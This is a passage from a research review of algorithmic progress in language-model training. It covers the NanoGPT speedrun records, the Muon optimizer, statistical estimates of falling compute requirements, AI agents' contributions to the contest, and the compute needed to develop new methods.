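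The contest rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) let participants change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. Results vary by chance, so each new record needs enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The clock covers training but not compiling the code. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, later banned a compiler setting that saved three seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

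These are some of the larger steps:

| Date | Change | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min |
| October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min |
| October 2024 | New activation function, extra normalization and other changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min |
| November 2024 | Much longer texts with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for attention patterns | 7.2 min | 5.0 min |
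| 2026 | More 8-bit arithmetic, a large table of token sequences, fewer layers and other changes | 67.6 s | 39.9 s |
| October 2026 | Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 s | 6.7 s |

In April 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI coding agent. These records, from 36 contributors, cut training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. On a log scale, imported ideas account for 55% of the gain and invented ones for 14%.

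Most of the changes were also fairly simple. METR attributes a factor of 21 to changes it rates as shallow or moderate, such as upgrading PyTorch or adjusting the batch size during training, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. Switching to FlexAttention cut the training time by 30%, although the contributor only had to adopt a tool that others had built.

The contest's early records came mostly from applying published research. Muon was the only invention among the first 20, while a third of the later records were inventions. But the first 20 made training 15 times faster in eight months, and the next 57 only about doubled the speed in 14 months.

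The published history leaves out failed attempts, so it reveals little about how much work each gain took. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, May 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments that djdumpling and two classmates ran before they took 0.6 seconds off the record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 account by the contributor behind most of that drop, recommends having 20 bad ideas first and learning from them.

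### Muon

Muon is the contest's best-known contribution to large models. An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The usual choice, Adam, scales the change to each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a whole weight matrix at once. It keeps a running average G of the matrix's gradients. Any matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains their strengths. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, so every direction gets a similar strength and a few dominant ones no longer determine the update. Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead applies a formula to the matrix five times, which changes each strength x to

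3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

Repeating this brings most strengths to between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is accurate enough.

Jordan developed many of Muon's details in an earlier speed contest for image recognition, using an idea from a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. In the NanoGPT contest, Muon needed about a third less training text than Adam, used less memory and added under 2% to the running time. Its update needs each matrix's full gradient on one GPU, so the GPUs have to exchange more data. Spreading Muon's work across the eight GPUs cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes.

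According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, used Muon. This is good evidence that Muon is useful at scale, but it does not show how much of the 1.5-fold advantage remains at that scale.

Jordan tested the contest's full October 2024 recipe, including Muon, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag at 40% of the cost of Karpathy's replication. On the small model, that month's recipes were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. The two comparisons use different measures of quality, but they suggest that much, though not all, of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in model size. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) also finds similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger for the small model. None of the contest's methods clearly shows the strongly scale-dependent gains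 described in the previous section.

Some tricks probably work at only one size or on one machine. Jordan doubts that capping the model's output scores would help much larger models. In 2025, the contest model used fewer than 100 adjustable numbers to weight its various connections, and training ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 of them than with 64, possibly because of how the GPUs read memory. Such a saving counts in the contest but doesn't help someone training a different model.

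### Lookup tables and fixed data

The fastest time so far is 6.7 seconds, which *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported on October 28. Brunborg used the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This method cut the time by 83%, slightly more than the combined reduction from all other records since the start of 2025.

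The table helps most with text that rarely repeats. The test pages include passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. Hints reduced a model's loss on such passages from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. But most of the total gain came from more ordinary phrases.

This sixfold speed-up probably would not carry over to a large model. The table helps the small network with phrases it had no time to learn, but a model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned many of them. Counting GPU operations would also miss most of the work of building the table.

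The hints also blur the rule that data stays fixed. Karpathy's baseline trained on 10 billion tokens and the January 2025 record on only 0.73 billion, but Brunborg's system draws on 37 billion through the table. Apart from this exception, the contest can't measure gains from better data. The rules forbid even a better tokenizer, which one participant used in January 2025 to reach the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99.

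Q Labs runs the opposite contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun. Participants get only 100 million tokens and try to reach the lowest loss, and one track has almost no limits on hardware or time. The Slowrun's results are more relevant to developers who have plenty of chips but are running out of good training text.

### Operations saved and time saved

Gundlach had AI models estimate the tokens and FLOP behind each record to separate savings in operations from faster execution. From 2024 to early 2026, almost all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, and faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Jordan's figures give the same result for the first 20 records. Training time fell 15-fold and the number of tokens nearly 14-fold, so the time per token fell by a factor of about 1.1.

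According to Gundlach, there was little left to gain because Karpathy's baseline already used FlashAttention and other well-optimized software. The factor of 1.1 is also a net figure, because some changes made each token faster to process while others added work. Faster execution has probably become more important since then. One 2026 record cut the time from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds, largely by moving more of the model to 8-bit arithmetic.

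The contest's annual rate of improvement depends on which years one counts. A 31-fold gain over the first 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach instead spreads the gain in operations, roughly 30-fold, over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6-fold a year. The longer period makes more sense, since most of the gain came from existing ideas that the baseline did not yet use. The rate still depends on the end date. If the gain in training time is likewise spread over seven years, it is 1.8-fold a year up to the 39.9-second record and 2.4-fold with Brunborg's hints.

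The controlled experiments in the previous section imply almost the same rate as the contest for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, 1.58-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. But the two agree less closely for 2019 to 2023, the period that both cover, where the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold and the contest's rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that some contest methods do not scale, that participants tuned their code too closely to the contest, and that the experiments missed some useful methods.

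### The falling cost of GPT-2

The contest does not show what happened before 2024, so Gundlach also compared the cost of the original GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with Karpathy's replication. OpenAI's training run cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. Karpathy's cost $672 in 2024. Starting from $50,000, Gundlach divides the 75-fold reduction as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
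|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware per FLOP | 10 to 11 |
| Fewer operations, through better data and better use of it | About 3 |
| Better utilization and other gains in execution | About 2.25 |

The hardware factor may be too high. Gundlach's calculation uses a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, twice the chip's peak in ordinary 16-bit training. With the 16-bit figure, the hardware factor falls to 5.5, and the factor left for utilization doubles to about 4.5.

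The data factor is just as uncertain, because OpenAI did not publish how many passes it made over its training text. Gundlach assumes 10 passes and about 100 billion tokens in total, but other estimates range from 12 to 100 passes. Karpathy matched the original GPT-2's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. For GPT-2 Small he needed fewer than 10 billion, about a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

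Gundlach attributes much of this gain to training once on a larger dataset instead of repeating a small one, and suspects that better text alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4. FineWeb-Edu may also resemble HellaSwag more than it resembles other tests. Multiplying the contest's 30-fold gain by a tenfold data gain would raise the annual gain from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold.

The cost has kept falling. In January 2026, Karpathy used many ideas from the contest to train a model for about $73 that surpassed the original GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests (quoted in Willison, 2026). He puts the total cost reduction at 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Part of that reduction comes from cheaper hardware. At the implied price of $3 per chip-hour, an H100 offers 6 to 13 times as much peak speed per dollar as OpenAI's chips did in 2019, depending on which peak figure is used. That leaves a reduction of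 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year for better methods, data and utilization.

Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, estimates that training GPT-2 has become 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019, according to METR. Gundlach's figure of 75 includes gains from cheaper chips and stops in 2024, while Whitfill's excludes those gains and includes the contest. Dividing 75 by 10 to remove the hardware gains and multiplying by 31 to add the contest's gives about 230, about a third of Whitfill's estimate.

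Most of the remaining difference seems to come from execution speed. Both researchers find that the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. That leaves faster execution to account for a factor of 17 to 26 in Whitfill's estimate and about 2.5 in Gundlach's. Whitfill's estimate includes the switch to 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention. Code that uses neither would waste most of an H100's speed, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 on different chips and probably used a larger share of their speed. Running old code on a new chip can therefore make software seem much more important.

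### AI agents in the contest

Four of METR's 77 records credit an AI agent together with a human. Each cut training time by 0.5 to 1.3%, and together they made training about 4% faster. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, much like the human records of the same period. One of the agents, Station, also found that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months, which no one had noticed. It is unclear how closely people directed these agents or how many attempts failed.

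Agents have since run much larger searches. For *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran two coding agents for two weeks, with about 100 human interventions. They worked on a version of the contest that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time, so participants can change little except the optimizer and its settings. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990.

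An average run took about 1.4 chip-hours, so the search would save more compute than it used only if the method also worked in far larger runs. In the 4.4-million-hour example at the start, a 2% saving would be 88,000 chip-hours, six times what the search used. But fewer steps save less time if the new optimizer takes longer per step.

The agents relied heavily on human ideas. The best recipe used a variant of Muon that one agent, after the researchers restarted it, found in a public submission. When Prime Intellect required each idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

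Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record had meanwhile fallen to 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
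| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days, and GPT-5.5's lasted about one. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in the May experiment, when it could read public submissions. The two tests differed in length and rules, but the gap between GPT-5.5's two results suggests that much of the earlier one came from other people's ideas.

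Most of the models found similar ideas, and the better ones ran more careful experiments. They repeated borderline tests, removed components that had stopped helping and returned to rejected ideas after the recipe changed. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after one run or because of a bug in their own code. Even the best runs produced no fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was because of the models or the narrow task.

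## Statistical estimates from released models

The speed contest tracks one small model, but developers have released hundreds of language models of all sizes since 2012. Researchers compare these models' release dates, training compute and performance to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Their main estimates range from a factor of about 3 to 60 per year.

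Most statistical estimates use one of two methods. The first fits an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its release date. The second picks a fixed capability level and draws a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute.

### Adding the date to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the Chinchilla formula, which has one term for limited model size and one for limited data. They added the assumption that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

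loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years since a reference date. The fit estimates the other quantities. If the growth rates g and h are positive, a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more training text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. A combined rate of 0.99 gives a halving time of 0.7 years, or 8.4 months.

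The 95% interval for the time it took required compute to halve is about 5 to 14 months. This means that required compute fell about 2.7-fold each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. Most later work rounds the 2.7 to 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6. Gundlach and colleagues ran the experiments described earlier to try to explain this trend.

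The data came from about 200 papers and 25 models that the researchers tested themselves. Of more than 400 models, 231 had a known date, size, amount of training text and loss on one of three old benchmarks, two from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank. These models date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. The estimate covers only the main training run, not later stages such as training a model to follow instructions or to reason. Over the whole period, growth in compute improved performance more than better methods did.

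Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation. Versions that let the exponents α and β change over time, which would make the gain depend on scale, did nearly as well, at 88 to 91%. The data therefore can't show whether new methods saved the same proportion of compute for small and large models.

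The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can distort the result. Suppose that the developers with the most data also have the best methods. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation includes only the data, so the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and too little to the passage of time, which makes progress look slower than it was. Progress looks faster than it was if developers with better methods use less data because they can beat their competitors without more.

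Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. The simulated true rate was 45% a year, but the fit gave 16.5% when dataset size and method quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much methods differ between developers, which nobody knows.

A comparison with controlled experiments suggests that the published rate is too high. The data exponent β is about 0.37 in those experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the published rate is about nine times too high. Progress would then be roughly 12% a year instead of 170%.

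That correction is probably too large. The experimental exponent describes how fast loss approaches a minimum above zero, while the preferred 2024 equation has no such minimum. A fitted curve that falls toward zero comes out flatter, even with a sound sample. Ho and colleagues report that including a minimum barely changes the halving time. Whitfill also notes that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

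### Lines through the most efficient models

In the second method, which needs no equation for loss, the researcher chooses a test score and lists each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The researcher then plots the logarithm of compute against the release date. The slope of the best-fitting line is the rate of progress.

The estimated rate of efficiency gains can depend heavily on the target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold reduction each year. At 88% accuracy, close to the best models of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a reduction of about 250,000-fold over a full year.

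Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. These are the rates at each level:

| Index score reached | Models on the line | Yearly reduction in compute |
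|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold |

The median slope is 16. Scher also averaged the slopes on a log scale, giving most weight to the levels from 15 to 45 and none to those above. The result was 57, rounded to 60 in the title. This average depends heavily on the level at 45, without which it would be about 25.

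At that level, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, by Epoch's estimate. Scher acknowledges that training methods did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. A critic discussing the post argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got an average of 44 and a median of 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still considered the median more reliable. The median is the better summary because the slopes are so scattered.

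Poor compute data also makes the results less reliable. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. For many others, Epoch estimates the figure from details such as the hardware. Errors in these estimates do not cancel out, because the trend line depends only on the models that used the least compute. A figure that is too low can therefore shift the line, while one that is too high usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a gain of about 200-fold a year because the compute figures for a few models were wrong.

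Missing models can also make a line too steep. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but there was no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have started the line lower and made it less steep. The critic expected missing models to make lines too shallow in most cases, since some of them would be the most efficient of their time.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

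Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress concerns new capabilities, and researchers measure it by comparing the compute used to train today's best model with the compute last year's methods would have needed for the same result. Nobody trains the model with the older methods, so researchers have to infer that compute from how performance grows with scale.

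Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate catch-up progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year. The comparison gives little information about how much Alibaba's strongest possible model had improved.

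Catching up is likely to be faster because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation, which the section on export controls covers). They also know the goal is achievable, and often know something about how the first developer achieved it.

Distilled models look very efficient because the usual compute figure leaves out the training of the stronger model they learn from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Scher counts distilled models because developers who want to catch up will normally use whatever models already exist. Including them makes sense when estimating how soon a smaller developer can match today's models, but it would be misleading in an estimate of frontier progress, since a developer can't distill a capability that no model has yet.

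Newer models can also take more compute to run. Scher scored each reasoning model at its highest effort setting, where it writes long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Qwen3-30B-A3B was more expensive to use than its larger predecessor because its answers took many more tokens, which offsets part of the apparent saving in training. Scher considers this minor for catastrophic risks, citing a study in which AI-developed exploits for software flaws cost about $24 per success. The critic replied that the cost of running a model does matter for most tasks people now want done.

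Training after the main run raises a similar problem, because its benefits show up in the test scores but its compute is mostly missing from the data. Scher believes this compute was under 10% of the main run's for the great majority of the models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. As developers use more compute at this stage, leaving it out will make newer models look increasingly efficient.

Overall, Scher expected catch-up progress of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. To make this testable, Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, the most efficient model to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would need 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with the original's 3.8 × 10^24 or so. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, about a 13-fold reduction, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the coming year. A fair check requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected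 the index's mix of tests to change.

### How the same models give 3 and 30

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure progress at the frontier without relying on a single test, because tests usually become too easy for new models within a year or two. They used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model has a capability and each test a difficulty. The expected score is 50% when the two are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

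They then separated compute from methods with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and b measures how good the methods are. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share algorithms and data. This reduces the problem that Whitfill described. But they had only three usable families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each.

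The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This result is very sensitive to k. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose their training compute grew fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates for the most compute-intensive models.

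- For Llama 2, k is 0.20. With unchanged methods, a gain of 0.55 would take e^(0.55/0.20) ≈ 16 times as much compute. Developers used only 5 times as much, so better methods account for a factor of 16/5, or about 3.
- For Llama 3.1, k is 0.12. The same gain would take e^(0.55/0.12) ≈ 98 times as much compute, and better methods account for 98/5, or about 20.

The step from 20 to 30 comes from following different models. Instead of the most capable models, a researcher can follow those with the highest b, meaning the most capable for their compute. These may be small models that are nowhere near the frontier of capability, so this choice is closer to catch-up progress. With distilled models included, the paper reports these yearly reductions:

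| Source of k | Most capable models | Most capable for their compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 30-fold |

Most of the difference between 3 and 30 thus comes from the value of k, which is based on four models in each case. The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried other ways of analyzing the data:

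| Method | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| k from all models together | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Lines at fixed levels of capability | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

Estimating k from all models together overstates the effect of compute, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods. The researchers expected this to make their estimate of progress too slow. Including the date in the regression should help, but dates and compute rise together, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The lines at fixed capability have the same weakness as Scher's. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply progress of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

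Leaving out distilled models changed the central estimate only slightly, from about 5-fold to about 6-fold. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models may have remained in the smaller sample.

Tuning models to well-known tests could also inflate the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares capability estimates from tests that leading developers have reported with estimates from tests they haven't. Estimates from the reported tests were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about twice the training compute at the average k, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it is real and built up over several years, it explains little of the trend. It would matter more for catch-up estimates if developers of small models tune them more heavily to the tests.

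### Ho's 2026 review and later evidence

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year when all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho stresses that this is a judgment that might change from one day to the next. Ho also reports that the 95% interval for the 2024 estimate widened to 1.5- to 64-fold a year after an update to the data.

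Ho's figure is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes training after the main run. An earlier analysis by Ho and Arden Berg found that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. That gain came from one innovation, however, and there is too little public data to convert it into a yearly rate.

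A simpler comparison gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU. Ho uses the rise in MMLU scores with compute among OpenAI's earlier models to estimate an improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year. Another estimate in the review, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, is 3-fold, with a range of 2 to 40.

Ho also doubts that better algorithms alone could sustain a tenfold gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply nearly a million-fold gain between two models with broadly similar designs. Ho suggests that better data, including text generated by other models, may account for most of the gain, and that the rest could come from methods whose advantage grows with compute, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Neither explanation clearly accounts for the whole trend.

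Epoch AI had published no newer estimate of this rate by September 2026, and researchers still use the older figures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 that combines estimates from the 2024 paper, Ho's review and Scher's post. The top of that range describes catching up, while the bottom comes from the main training run alone. Treating the whole range as uncertainty about one quantity therefore overstates how much the researchers disagree.

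A newer study is harder to reconcile with fast progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of compute in the main training run, they estimated the score that only the best models exceed. The boundary they fitted to older models still fitted newer ones well on four of six tests, but in mathematics the boundary kept rising.

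If required compute had fallen 10-fold a year for every ability, the boundary should have moved on all six tests. But the study tracks a high percentile among thousands of models, many of which may use methods far from the best. A few very efficient models could determine the lines in Scher's analysis without moving that percentile much. The results suggest that progress has been uneven across abilities, and that averaging over tests hides much of this unevenness.

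### What a steady yearly rate combines

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects to the idea of a single rate and argues that three seemingly consistent estimates are similar largely by coincidence. Ho and colleagues found that required compute halves every 8 months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency improves fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models.

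Byrnes thinks the 8-month figure mostly reflects gains from the transformer and from Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues found that these gains depend on scale, so they grow as developers add compute even if their methods stay the same.

Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. If a company's utilization drops from 60% to 40% when it builds a larger cluster, and its engineers then restore it to 60%, the company could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But an outsider who already counts the additional chips at 60% utilization would count that gain twice by also multiplying by 1.5. Byrnes is unsure what Amodei meant. A fourfold rate may also describe only recent years.

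According to Byrnes, distillation also makes running models more efficient. As the largest models improve, developers distill them into better small models, which then reach performance that once required a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats a 3.2-fold yearly gain in running efficiency as confirming the 2024 training estimate because the two rates are close. If Byrnes is right about the causes, their similarity is weak evidence for the training estimate. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, 13-fold a year since 2023, but prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition, so this figure is not an estimate of training efficiency.

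Byrnes also roughly breaks down the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster execution and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses meant to show that the total is plausible.

This criticism matters more for forecasts than for the historical record. If a small developer today needs a tenth of the compute that last year's leader used, a regulator has to deal with that whatever the cause. Projecting the same rate several years ahead assumes that every important cause will continue, including the growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing.

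How much this distorts an estimate depends on how the researcher measures progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure it every few months and concludes that their own figures are only slightly distorted, since compute grows only modestly in that time. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers eleven years and eight orders of magnitude in compute, so growing scale could account for much more of it.

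## How much compute it takes to find better methods

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on compute might also slow the discovery of methods that would make those limits less effective. Forecasts of algorithmic progress usually assume instead that researchers will keep finding better methods at a similar rate. Many of the methods behind today's models took little compute to develop, but more recent ones took far more. Leading developers now use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

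### A catalogue of 36 methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it, estimated the training compute of every model in the paper, including ablations, and added up the figures. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. These are some of the entries:

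| Method | Year | Compute in the paper (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which spreads training memory over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| PTD-P, which splits a model across chips in several ways | 2021 | Negligible | 479,000 |
| Chinchilla's scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
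| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |

FlashAttention's hardware figure is slightly more than the peak speed of eight A100s. At 40% utilization, one H100 could do all the operations in about 440 hours, which is a ten-thousandth of the 4.4 million chip-hours in the worked example at the start.

Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training runs. Eight of them do the same mathematics faster or spread it over more chips. The trained model would be the same, so researchers can time a few forward and backward passes instead of training a model to check its quality. The ninth is SentencePiece, a program that splits text into tokens.

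Such tests can still require many chips at once. Six of the eight tests used the equivalent of at least eight H100s, and PTD-P used the equivalent of about 485. A limit on hardware could therefore affect this kind of research, even though a limit on operations would hardly affect it.

FlashAttention is also mathematically exact, but it isn't among the nine. Dao and colleagues trained whole models to show how much time the kernel saved in practice. Those runs account for most of the compute in its entry, and finding the method probably required much less.

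Among the other 27 methods, compute per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper computing explains only part of the growth.

### What a cap would have excluded

Barnett then counted how many of these papers would have fitted under various caps. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have excluded only about half of the methods, and so would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

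The result changes when the methods are sorted by date. The table shows how many methods in Barnett's list fit under a cap of roughly 10^21 FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-2, and under two looser caps.

| Published | Methods | Under 10^21 FLOP | Under 10^22 | Under 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The strictest cap would have excluded a third of the methods published up to 2022 but all of those from 2024. Some of this shift may come from how the catalogue was compiled. Developers tend to cite their own work, and five of the eight methods from 2024 came from DeepSeek itself, which tested them for use in its own large models. The researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had it.

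Barnett could estimate hardware for 23 methods, of which 13 fit under the cap of eight H100s. None of the 23 dates from 2024, so the finding is less informative about recent research.

If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to develop. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

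The effect of a cap also depends on its design. One version that Barnett describes gives each developer a budget that resets, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. FlashAttention's experiments would fit into one month. The Chinchilla experiments would take almost nine years and the multi-token prediction experiments would take 32 years, unless researchers could learn the same things from smaller runs.

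### What published papers leave out

The catalogue includes only the experiments reported in successful papers. It misses failed attempts, which may have used much more compute, and later tests of whether a method still works in large models. It also leaves out the earlier research that each method built on, everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and all post-training methods.

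The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but as Barnett points out, researchers could have managed with less than these figures. People with fewer chips would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and choose ideas that take less compute to test.

A count of methods also treats them all as equally valuable. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer and Chinchilla's split between model size and data account for most of the efficiency gain up to 2023. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the experiments behind the transformer but blocked those behind Chinchilla's split.

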